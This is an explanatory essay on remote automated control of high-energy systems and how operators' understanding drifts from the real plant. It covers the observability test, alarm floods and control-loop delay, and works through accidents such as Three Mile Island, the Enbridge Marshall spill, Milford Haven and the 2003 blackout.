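# Remote automated control of high-energy systems and the gap in operators' understanding

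## What it means to control a powerful system from a distance

In remote automated control, computers run machinery under the supervision of people who do not touch it and may be far away. Companies and governments run power stations, electricity grids, pipelines, railways, mines and weapons this way. A large example is the mining company Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth, Western Australia. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes how staff there direct equipment at iron ore mines some 1,500 km to the north. They oversee more than 360 self-driving trucks, nearly 40 autonomous drills and a mostly autonomous railway. Jess Cowie, a former manual driller who now directs the drills from Perth, told the reporter that she still puts holes in the ground, but without the dust and the noise.

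According to Rio Tinto's *How did one of the world's largest robots end up here?* (2019), a person in the Perth operations centre sets the route of a train carrying about 28,000 tonnes of ore. Computers on the train and in Perth then hold it to the speed limit, keep it clear of other trains and check that nothing is blocking the level crossings, so nobody in Perth works a throttle or a brake. If a wheel develops a fault or a coupling breaks, the system stops the train automatically.

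A high-energy system stores or moves enough energy to kill people or destroy equipment if control fails. Loaded ore trains, reactors and power grids are examples. The operator is the person responsible for running such a system at a given time, whether from a cab, a control room beside the plant or a desk in another city.

### A tank, a valve and a stuck float

A petrol tank is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and walls 3 metres high. Petrol flows out to customers at a varying rate, and a valve on the inlet has to keep the level at 2 metres. A float measures the level. A controller compares the measurement with the 2-metre target, which engineers call the setpoint. A motor, the actuator, then opens the valve a little if the level is low and closes it a little if the level is high. This repeating cycle of measuring, comparing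 and acting is a control loop. It works because the level obeys a simple balance:

rate of change of level = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

The level holds steady only when inflow equals outflow, and the loop keeps adjusting the inflow until it does.

A person could do the same job by watching the float and turning the valve. In supervisory control, a computer runs the loop while a person chooses the setpoint, watches the level and steps in when something looks wrong. Most such tanks also have a protection system, automatic equipment that shuts down, disconnects or brakes when some quantity crosses a limit. In this tank, it could be a second float at 2.8 metres, wired to its own shut-off valve.

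The computer and the operator each act on a process model, a picture of the system's state and behaviour. The computer's model may consist of one float reading and a rule for moving the valve. The operator's model is richer and includes where the pipes lead, how fast the level usually changes and how far to trust the float.

Suppose the float sticks at 2 metres while inflow and outflow are equal, and customers then draw 5 litres a second less. The controller computes no difference from the setpoint, so it leaves the valve where it is. The level rises by 3 centimetres a minute while the screen still shows 2 metres. After about 27 minutes the petrol reaches the upper float and the shut-off valve closes. Without that second float, petrol would run over the wall six or seven minutes later. Until the shut-off, the operator reads the screen correctly but has an understanding gap, which is a difference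 between what the system and its automation are doing or will do and what the operator believes.

### From hand valves to computers that run the loops

For most of industrial history, the person who controlled a process stood next to it. Workers in an old paper mill listened to the boiler and felt the moving sheet for moisture before they turned a valve. Early on, instruments began to let operators work at a distance. Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control* describes how the first chart recorders of the Bristol Company, an American instrument maker, were mechanically linked to the sensor. By 1920, electrical transmission let the recorder sit several miles away, and the company also sold electric valves that a person watching the chart could operate from there.

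Radioactive materials forced a more complete separation between operator and material in the 1940s, because nobody could safely handle them directly. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois built mechanical arms that worked behind a shield. Goertz, in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, recalls that an early electric version had a separate switch for each motion, and that people used it by trial and error. The laboratory then turned to paired arms, which Chun, Rimando and Hamel (2025) date to 1948. The operator moved one arm, and its partner behind the shield copied the movement. A push against the far arm also produced a push against the operator's hand. Goertz considered this essential because handling an object is a series of collisions, and an arm that does not yield will damage what it touches.

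Goertz estimated that the paired arms did most laboratory jobs about ten times as fast as the switch-driven kind. But in tests by the Aerospace Medical Laboratory, jobs took roughly eight times as long with Argonne's Model 8 arms as by hand, and Goertz thought even that figure made the arms look too good, because the testers had picked only jobs the arms could do. So working at a distance made operators less skillful even when they made every movement themselves and could feel the result.

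The third step took away the operators' movements. Bennett (2002) recounts in *Control and the Digital Computer* that by 1950 the large instrument companies all sold pneumatic controllers, each running a single loop. Plants soon depended on them. Pitt describes an American company that designed a refinery for an Asian country in 1951. Officials there asked the company to remove most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have work reading gauges and turning valves, and they were willing to accept poorer performance. The designers studied the request and answered that it was impossible.

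At first, digital computers were installed to supervise these controllers. At Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a computer with 103 input measurements and 14 outputs went on line in March 1959. Bennett reports that five of the outputs moved reactor feed valves directly, while the other nine changed the setpoints of existing controllers. In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer recalls walking into a mill control room with a similar arrangement and seeing the controllers' knobs rotate with nobody near them. The engineer was "a bit spooked". Staff at that company often went back to running the process manually, and the computer was eventually used for little more than gathering data.

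They could go back because the separate controllers were still there. Pitt points out that a plant of this kind kept working with the computer switched off. Plants lost that fallback when the computer ran the loops itself, as it did from November 1962 at a soda ash plant in Fleetwood, England, owned by the chemical company ICI. According to Bennett, that system had 224 measurements and 98 loops. Many process companies hesitated to follow, partly because they feared what would happen if the one main computer failed.

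### What the supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most widely used account of the work that remains for people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, divide it into five steps:

- Plan: decide what the automation should do, and when to start it up or shut it down.
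- Instruct: enter the plan into the computer.
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small changes to setpoints.
- Intervene: break into the loop to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
- Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

The steps run at different speeds. Operators alternate quickly between monitoring and small adjustments, take longer to give new instructions after an intervention, and take longer still to incorporate lessons into their plans. In *Automation*, Sheridan later added a sixth task, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. The addition makes sense because an operator who notices a problem has to work out what it is before responding usefully.

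The difficult work tends to fall to people. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy considered, automatic safeguards responded to extreme abnormalities by inserting rods or injecting coolant. Operators then had to take the follow-up actions, and they had to manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. One reason the report gave for leaving unusual situations to people was that engineers could not write equations for them or define a good outcome in numbers. Computers can do far more now than they could in 1984, but designers still have to anticipate a situation in some form before they can build or test a response to it.

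On a quiet shift, an operator can be responsible for an entire plant and have very little to do. Sheridan links automation with loss of skill, erratic workload, misplaced trust in the machine and the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility". Lisanne Bainbridge had called such side effects the "ironies of automation" in a 1983 paper.

### Physical distance, instruments and automation

An operator can be remote from a system in several ways, which do not always occur together. Physical distance, the most obvious, determines whether the operator can walk over and look, and how long help takes to arrive. Distance through instruments means that the operator knows the system only through sensors and displays, and misses anything the sensors do not measure. Distance through automation arises when a computer chooses the actions, so the operator has to work out what both the computer and the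 machinery are doing.

An operator a short walk from the machinery can be subject to both of the last two. Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines an ordinary control room as a place from which staff run the plant "by remote control". They reserve the term "remote operation" for command and control from outside the site boundary, and distinguish it from autonomy, which aims to do without people.

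The historical cases differ in which of the three distances they involve. Goertz's operators had a shield between themselves and the work, but they made every movement and felt the forces. A refinery operator in 1959 worked through instruments, and a computer had begun to alter the setpoints. The operators in Perth work at all three distances.

Automation adds an uncertainty that better sensors alone do not remove. Sheridan and Hennessy note that a supervisor always sees and acts through the computer. The supervisor may therefore be unable to tell whether the computer is adjusting its actions based on new measurements or carrying out a command without checking the result.

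Physical distance is harmful mainly because it takes away operators' means of checking what is happening at the plant. In *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations*, Johnsen and Winge (2023) observe that remote operators rely on information systems instead of the plant's sights, vibrations, smells and sounds. Hughes Green and colleagues add that a site without its own control room may have nobody there to tell the remote operator what is going on. In the petrol tank example, a worker with a dipstick would have found the stuck float in a minute.

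### Why companies do it anyway

The oldest reason to control machines from a distance is to keep people out of danger. *Intelligent Robotics and Remote Systems for the Nuclear Industry* (Wehe, Lee and colleagues, 1989) traces remote handling to the need to shield experimenters from radiation. It also records that robots did critical survey and recovery work after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where radiation in some places reached lethal levels. Mining has more ordinary hazards, such as travel. Rio Tinto used to drive train crews 1.5 million kilometres a year to and from their shift changes, and expected driverless trains to eliminate much of that travel. Its managing director for the Pilbara mines told the BBC that automation had made the business significantly safer. The company has an interest in saying so, but Robin Burgess-Limerick, a University of Queensland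 professor who has analysed incident reports from autonomous mining equipment, also describes a "step change" in safety.

Automation can also respond sooner than a person. Johnsen and Winge cite a system that steers F-16 fighter aircraft away from the ground without waiting for the pilot, and that had averted four disasters in service by 2017. They also cite an estimate that automated well control in drilling would reduce the risk from human failure by about 90% compared with traditional well control. That estimate came from an analysis of the design, and the system had not yet been proven in operation.

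Automated control makes money by keeping systems running more steadily. Pitt reports that the Port Arthur computer raised the conversion of propylene to gasoline from 80% to 91% and paid for itself in less than three years. Rio Tinto says productivity at its mines rose by about 15% because machines do not stop for breaks or shift changes. Its crewed trains typically stopped three times on a journey to change drivers, which added more than an hour.

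Remote operation can also need few staff. In Perth one operator oversees about 25 trucks, although Rio Tinto says that nobody has lost a job to automation and that it has moved drivers to other work. Equinor's *Norway's first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017) set out a plan to run the Valemon gas platform, which normally has nobody on board, from Bergen with 14 operators over seven shifts, or two at a time. The oil company Aker BP plans a larger project for 2027, when it intends to run its whole Yggdrasil field in the North Sea from Stavanger. Staff there will be able to start up the processing plant, operate it and bring it to a safe state without manual work offshore, according to Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations*.

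### The problem that remains

These gains are real, and few people in these industries propose going back to hand valves. The difficulties lie in the new demands on operators. Burgess-Limerick told the BBC that mining staff, in the field and in control centres, work with screens that could be better, and that some field workers have lost track of what was happening around them as a result. Control room workloads can become overwhelming. Some people become so sure that a driverless truck will stop that they put themselves in its path. On the Pilbara railway, an autonomous train ran into the back of a broken-down one, and the workers repairing the front of the stopped train got clear just before the impact.

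Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), also found weaknesses before start-up when it audited the Yggdrasil project in May 2026. It called control from shore a significant change from traditional operation and found four breaches of its requirements. One concerned the qualification of automated sequences, the work of establishing that they are fit for use, and another concerned an emergency disconnection function.

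Operators of such systems are responsible for handling events that the designers did not foresee. Their knowledge of the machinery is second-hand, and if the automation has been working well, they have had little recent practice in controlling it themselves. The problem is to explain how their understanding of the system comes to differ from the system itself, and how situations arise that neither they nor the automation are prepared for. It is also to determine how far design, training and regulation can help before companies begin running reactors remotely in the same way.

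## What readings, delays and alarms tell a distant operator

An operator who knows a system only through its instruments has to infer the machinery's condition from the readings. The operator can get this wrong even when the readings contain all the information needed. When two different conditions produce the same readings, the operator cannot tell from those readings which condition the machinery is in.

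### When two conditions give the same reading

Control engineers have a test for this ambiguity. They ask whether a system is observable, a property that the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. The test describes the system by its state, x, a list of the quantities that determine how it will behave. For a linear system with no outside inputs, two equations connect the state to the readings:

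x′ = Ax

y = Cx

Here x′ is the rate at which the state x changes, and the matrix A (a grid of numbers) describes how the quantities in the state affect one another. The readings are y, and the matrix C describes which quantities each instrument responds to. The system is observable if someone who knows A and C can work out x by watching y for a while.

Watching a reading over time can give more information than a single glance. The reading gives the equation y = Cx, its rate of change gives y′ = CAx, the change in that rate gives y″ = CA²x, and so on. For a state with n quantities, engineers stack C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix and find its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The system is observable exactly when the rank is n (full rank), because n unknowns need n independent equations. Higher powers of A add no new information.

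The petrol tank can fail the test if the level is steady and the float has a constant, unknown error. The state has two quantities, the true level and the sensor's offset. Neither changes, so A contains only zeros. The float's reading is their sum, so C = [1 1] and CA = [0 0], which leaves one equation for two unknowns. A reading of 2.0 metres could mean a true level of 2.0 metres and an accurate float, or a true level of 2.6 metres and a float that reads 0.6 metres low. An operator can't tell which from the readings, however long they watch.

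A second sensor with no offset, perhaps a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, adds the row [1 0] to C and raises its rank to two. The gauge gives the level, and the difference between the instruments gives the offset. But the second sensor has to be independent. If a technician set both instruments against the same wrong mark, both rows are [1 1] and the rank is still one. If each sensor may have its own error, there are three unknowns and only two readings, so a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which sensor has it. For important measurements, plants often install three sensors and act on the value that at least two agree on. This works unless two sensors fail in the same way.

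Disturbing the system can also help reveal a sensor's offset. Suppose a worker closes the inlet and lets the tank drain through a pipe whose flow is proportional to the level. The level then falls at a rate of a times its current value while the offset stays constant, so CA = [−a 0] and the observability matrix has rank two, even with a single float. The reading settles at −0.6 metres when the tank is empty, which exposes the error. Operators do something similar when they move a valve slightly to see whether a suspicious reading responds.

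The test assumes that the process model, A and C, is correct. It also shows only that the readings contain the answer, which a person reading them at night may still not find.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened, as it should have, and the reactor shut down. The pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the event, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it.

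In the control room, the lamp for the valve went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The lamp would have gone out whether the valve had closed, jammed halfway or stayed wide open. In the observability test, the lamp's row in C therefore had a zero in the column for the valve's position.

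Other instruments did depend on the relief valve's position. The temperature in the downstream pipe reached 285°F (141°C), and an emergency procedure listed 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve there had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew were used to a hot pipe. The shift supervisor also knew that the relief valve had just opened, and reasoned that the pipe had not had time to cool.

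The most damaging reading was the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling circuit under pressure. No instrument measured how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators judged it from this level. In normal operation, a high level meant plenty of water in the circuit. But with a valve open at the top of the pressuriser, water and steam moved up into it, and the level rose even though the circuit as a whole was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so a few minutes into the accident they sharply reduced the emergency flow.

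The operators had a correct reading and a process model that had been right on every previous shift. But the open valve had changed the relationship between the pressuriser level and the amount of water (mathematically, it had changed A and C), and nothing on the panel showed this change.

The condition of the control room at Three Mile Island made the stuck-open relief valve harder to notice. According to testimony to the President's Commission, a shift supervisor had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit there, and a maintenance tag covered an indicator light for one of the emergency feedwater valves. Those valves were closed when they should have been open, and the operators took eight minutes to discover it. The commission judged that this delay had little effect on the outcome but added to the confusion. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke,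 Sirkin and colleagues (2026) also note that the single-line printer that listed events was too slow for real-time decisions and at one stage ran more than two and a half hours behind. They propose physical switches that move to match the state of the system, although a switch driven by the command to the relief valve, rather than by the valve's actual position, would have misled the crew just as the valve's indicator lamp did.

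A supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and at 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a second valve in the same line. By then more than 32,000 gallons of coolant had escaped, over a third of what the circuit held. About half of the core melted. The containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material, but the reactor never ran again.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, an operator in Edmonton, Alberta, was carrying out a planned shutdown of Line 6B, a 30-inch oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge. At 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of the shutdown, a split about 2 metres long opened in the pipe in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, some 2,400 km from the operator.

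According to *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the control room received three alarms almost at once, for an invalid pressure, low pressure at the inlet of the Marshall pump station and an automatic shutdown of that station. The operator was stopping the Marshall pumps in those same seconds and attributed the alarms to that. By 6:03 p.m. the leak detection software had raised an alarm in its category for the largest leaks. This software calculates how much oil should be flowing between points on the line, compares the result with the flow meters, and raises an alarm when too much is missing. At 6:05 the analyst responsible for the software told the operator that the cause was column separation.

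Column separation is a gap in the oil, formed by a pocket of vapour where the pressure falls low enough for the oil to vaporise. It is common on high ground and during startups and shutdowns, and operators usually close the gap by pumping in more oil to raise the pressure. The software's calculations are based on a pipe full of liquid, so they become unreliable when there is a gap. The software also gives the same indications for any large void, whether the oil has drained downhill or escaped through a hole.

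The leak alarm cleared a few minutes later, as it does after any shutdown, because the software has no imbalance to detect once the oil stops flowing. The two operators on duty took this as reassurance. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero for the ten hours the line was due to be idle.

The night shift's Line 6B operator said nobody had passed on the alarms. The operator knew that the upstream pump station at Niles was out of service for an inspection, and so expected a difficult startup with low pressures. Pumping began at about 4:04 a.m. The leak alarm returned at 4:12, and that shift's analyst again diagnosed column separation. Company rules required operators to stop the line if they had not restored the column within ten minutes. A shift lead instead used a draft procedure that allowed time to fill the pipe first, and estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes.

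During the startup, which lasted almost an hour, the pressure leaving Marshall never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch. The operator wondered aloud to a colleague at the receiving terminal in Sarnia, Ontario, whether the line had drained, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At about 5 a.m. the operator reported pumping in roughly 396,000 gallons of oil an hour, and staff in Sarnia confirmed that only 71,062 gallons had arrived since the startup began. The shift lead ordered a shutdown.

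These figures could have shown whether the pipe had ruptured or only contained a vapour gap. Both give a pressure reading near zero, but the volume of oil distinguishes them, given time. A gap in an intact pipe has a limited size, so once it is full, about as much oil must leave the far end as enters the pipe. The shift lead's 20-minute estimate was in effect a prediction of when this would happen, and it was wrong. One of Enbridge's procedures treated a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

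The staff explained the failed prediction by assuming a bigger gap. In a call that began at 6:35 a.m., the analyst told the on-call supervisor that the oil was filling the line instead of flowing through it. The analyst also said the leak alarm was false because column separation, the suspected gap in the oil, made the software unreliable. But the alarm was also evidence against the gap. The supervisor, who had 20 years of operating experience, told the staff to "do it over again". They pumped from about 7:20 to 7:52, and the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. At the end of the shift, the operator told Sarnia that "something about this feels wrong".

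Several experienced people made the same mistake partly because the innocent explanation had so often been right. Leak alarms led to between 1.6 and 4.2 calls to the analysts per shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year, and the night analyst attributed three out of five calls to column separation. Few of the staff had ever experienced a rupture. Any one alarm was therefore unlikely to mean a leak. But evidence specific to this line pointed the other way, and nobody checked it. The ground around Marshall is fairly flat, and the records showed only three earlier alarms on Line 6B that staff had attributed to column separation, none of them near Marshall. An unnecessary shutdown would also have done much less harm than pumping into a rupture, since it delays some oil rather than spilling it.

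Staff in the same Enbridge control centre had also misread a rupture at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in March 1991. They mistook it for column separation and instrument error, and pumped for more than an hour into a line that spilled 1.7 million gallons. That accident led to the ten-minute rule, but according to one operator, staff were used to exceeding it by 2010.

The morning shift's operator reviewed the stored data, saw the large pressure drop at Marshall during the original shutdown, and told a shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought it unnecessary, saying, "We haven't had any phone calls." Residents had been calling the local emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched with gas detectors, which respond poorly to crude oil, and had not called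 Enbridge. Staff in Edmonton learned of the spill at 11:17 a.m., when a gas utility worker called to report oil in a creek, and began closing the valves within a minute.

The line spilled about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres), and the NTSB calculated that Enbridge pumped 81% of that into the line during the two startups. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, but nobody died. The cleanup had cost more than $767 million by mid-2012. Canada's National Energy Board also blamed repeated misreading of alarms and failure to follow approved procedures.

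### What delay does to control

At Marshall, the operators expected to wait for the pressure to recover, and during that wait a leaking line looked much like a refilling one. Delay can also cause sensible corrections to create problems when someone is trying to steer a system continuously.

Suppose a control loop works at 2 radians per second, so the fastest swings it can usefully correct take about 3.1 seconds per cycle. If sending readings and commands over a network adds half a second, each correction arrives 2 × 0.5 = 1 radian later, or about 57 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that it can take at its working frequency before it becomes unstable. Designers commonly aim for a margin of 45 to 60 degrees, so a half-second delay can use up all of it.

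For example, a remote controller might keep a vehicle in the centre of a lane by moving it sideways at 2 metres per second for every metre of error. Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre too far left when the controller starts work. Without delay, it returns smoothly to the centre and never crosses it. With a half-second delay, the controller acts on the old reading of 1 metre throughout the first half second, by which time the vehicle has reached the centre and is still moving right at 2 metres per second. For the next half second, the controller reacts to errors that no longer exist and carries the vehicle 50 centimetres past the centre. The vehicle then swings back past the centre to the left by a smaller amount, and the swings gradually die out.

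If the delay is a full second, the vehicle ends up 1.5 metres to the right, farther out than it began, and each later swing is larger. Without delay, this simple loop has 90 degrees of phase margin. A half-second delay reduces this to 33 degrees, and a one-second delay subtracts about 115 degrees, more than the entire margin.

A human operator has the same problem. The operator turns the wheel, sees nothing happen, turns it further, and then finds that both movements have taken effect. Gentler corrections help. At 1 radian per second, a half-second delay adds only 29 degrees of phase lag, but the loop then takes twice as long to correct an error.

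With longer delays, people tend to stop steering continuously. In the 1960s, William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, studied people working a remote manipulator with delays of a few seconds. They adopted a strategy now known as "move and wait", making a small movement and waiting to see its result before making the next. This avoids oscillation because each decision is based on a reading that already reflects the last action. But it is slow, since a task that needs 20 movements with a three-second delay involves a minute of waiting.

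The strategy also requires the machinery to stay still in the meantime. A manipulator arm will do that, but a loaded train on a downhill slope or a generator drifting out of step with the grid will not. Companies therefore leave the fast control loops to computers on site and give the distant operator slower decisions, such as setting a route or a target. A delay of a second or two matters little to an operator choosing a train's next destination, but it matters again if the local automation fails and the operator has to take over the controls.

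### Too many alarms

Nobody can watch several thousand readings at once, so operators rely on alarms to direct their attention. On older control panels, each alarm needed its own lamp, wiring and space, so engineers had to be selective. In a computerised control room, an alarm costs almost nothing to add, and companies added a great many.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives the example of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion on 24 July 1994.

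On the morning of the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, an electrical storm disturbed several units and lightning started a fire. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, whose equipment could not handle it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

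In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds on average. The refinery had configured 87% of its roughly 2,000 alarms as high priority, so the priority levels were of little use in choosing which alarms to respond to.

Industry guidance now sets numerical limits for alarms. The table gives the main ones from *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), published by the IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers. The Centre took them from a 2016 American standard, ISA-18.2, and a guide by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users.

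| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The IChemE Safety Centre counts a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do. The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the reading recover. At that pace, the two operators at Milford Haven would have needed about 23 hours to deal with the alarms from their last 11 minutes. The guidance also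 suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority.

Many plants would struggle to meet these limits. Incident investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, while the target average would allow 72. The guidance has changed since 2021. The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), includes new material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

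A shorter alarm list would not have been enough at Milford Haven. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and the screens, which gave no overview of the process. The operators needed to see that liquid was entering a vessel and none was leaving. The same comparison of inflow and outflow governs the petrol tank, and would have exposed the rupture at Marshall. It is easy to make when a display shows the two flows side by side, but operators with a list of 275 separate alarms have to reconstruct it themselves.

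### When the alarms stop

The absence of alarms can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm system has failed, and the screen looks the same in both cases. An operator who has learned to rely on alarms will usually assume that nothing is wrong.

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a grid company in Ohio, failed without notifying the operators. Their screens still showed measurements from the grid, but nothing flashed or sounded when a measurement crossed its limit. At 2:27 a high-voltage line tripped and automatically reconnected. A neighbouring company, American Electric Power, telephoned a few minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and reported no sign of a problem.

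In the next hour, both of the company's servers that hosted the alarm software failed, and screens that normally refreshed within a few seconds took up to a minute. Technical staff received an automatic page about the servers and restarted them, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again.

Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines into the Cleveland area sagged into trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators could have shed load or asked for more generation nearby, but they did not know they needed to. Several people outside the control room called to report trouble, much as the Sarnia operator later did at Marshall, and the operators weighed those calls against screens that looked normal. They did not realise until about 3:42 that the alarms were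 not working.

The regional coordinator, a separate organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid, might have caught the problem. It used a state estimator, a program that combines many overlapping measurements to calculate the condition of the whole network and pick out readings that do not fit. The program is the practical counterpart of the observability test, since it needs enough independent measurements and a correct map of which lines are connected. That afternoon the map was wrong, and an analyst switched off the program's automatic runs to correct the map, then forgot to switch them back on. After someone noticed, another line missing from the map kept the program from producing a usable answer for much of the time until about 4:04 p.m., when it was working properly again.

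Two minutes later another major line disconnected, and the failure spread too quickly for anyone to stop it. Within about seven minutes some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

The alarm failure contributed to the blackout, but so did untrimmed trees, which brought down the lines, and the company's failure to study how weak its system was that day. Without working alarms, the operators remained unaware of the problem for more than an hour in which they could still have acted. A regular signal confirming that the alarm software was running would have let them tell a quiet grid from a failed alarm system, just as a second sensor lets operators tell the true level from an offset in the reading.

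### False and missing displays

In all of these accidents the misleading information was unintentional. An attacker can deliberately create the same gap in operators' understanding, and the instrument readings may then agree because the attacker has manipulated them to match.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed, run under conditions that damaged them, while the operators' screens showed normal values. The staff could see that machines were breaking, but their displays did not show why, and they could reasonably have suspected faulty parts or poor assembly. Iran took roughly 1,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, and outside analysts have attributed many of those losses to Stuxnet. More sensors would have helped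 little if their readings had passed through the same compromised equipment. An independent check would have needed its own path to the operator, such as a separate gauge on the machine.

In an attack on Ukrainian grid companies in December 2015, operators could see what was happening but could not stop it. Some watched the pointer move across their screens as the attackers opened circuit breakers, and found they could no longer control the computer. About 225,000 customers lost power. Crews restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and people were close enough to reach it.

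The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost communication with the grid companies' control rooms, so operators there could neither see the sites' condition nor send them commands. The turbines and panels kept generating because their local controllers did not need the connection, and the heating plant kept supplying its customers. Unlike the staff at Natanz, the Polish operators could tell that they had lost their information. But they could not have remotely ordered the farms to reduce their output if the grid had required it that day.

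## How automatic control can hide a fault and hand it over late

Operators can lose a warning even when the automation is working properly, unlike at FirstEnergy, where the alarm software failed. A control loop holds a reading at its setpoint, so when a fault starts to move the reading, the loop cancels the movement. The reading stays normal until the controller has no capacity left to compensate, and by then the fault may be large.

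### A leak behind a steady level

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres supplies water to a process that uses 6 litres per second. The inlet valve can deliver up to 10 litres per second. An alarm sounds when the level falls half a metre below its setpoint, a shortfall of 1,000 litres. A leak then opens and grows by 0.1 litre per second every minute.

Without a controller, the inflow stays at 6 litres per second and the leak lowers the level from the start. After t minutes the leak is 0.1t litres per second, and the total lost is

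60 × 0.1 × t² ÷ 2 = 3t² litres

where the 60 converts minutes to seconds. The loss reaches 1,000 litres after about 18 minutes, when the leak is 1.8 litres per second.

An ideal controller replaces every litre as it escapes. The inflow rises with the leak, and the level stays flat for 40 minutes, until the leak reaches 4 litres per second and the valve is fully open. The level then starts to fall, and the alarm sounds at about 58 minutes, when the leak has reached 5.8 litres per second. By this time about 10,000 litres have escaped, ten times as much as escapes before the alarm in the tank without a controller.

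The two alarms look the same to an operator because in both cases the level is half a metre low and falling by about 5.5 centimetres a minute. But an operator who gets the alarm at 18 minutes can open the valve further and hold the level for another 22 minutes while someone looks for the leak. An operator who gets it at 58 minutes can't do this because the valve is already fully open.

The valve's position showed the leak all along. An alarm set to sound when the inflow passed 7 litres per second would have gone off after 10 minutes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and proposed that the automatic equipment should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. A leak is harder to detect this way when demand varies, because the valve also moves in response to demand. The alarm would then have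 to compare the inflow with the amount the process receives.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) when its outer right engine lost power. The pilots were at the controls, so physical distance did not contribute to what followed.

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left, which raised the right wing, and it could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show the wheel moving while the aircraft stayed almost level:

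| Time (a.m.) | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

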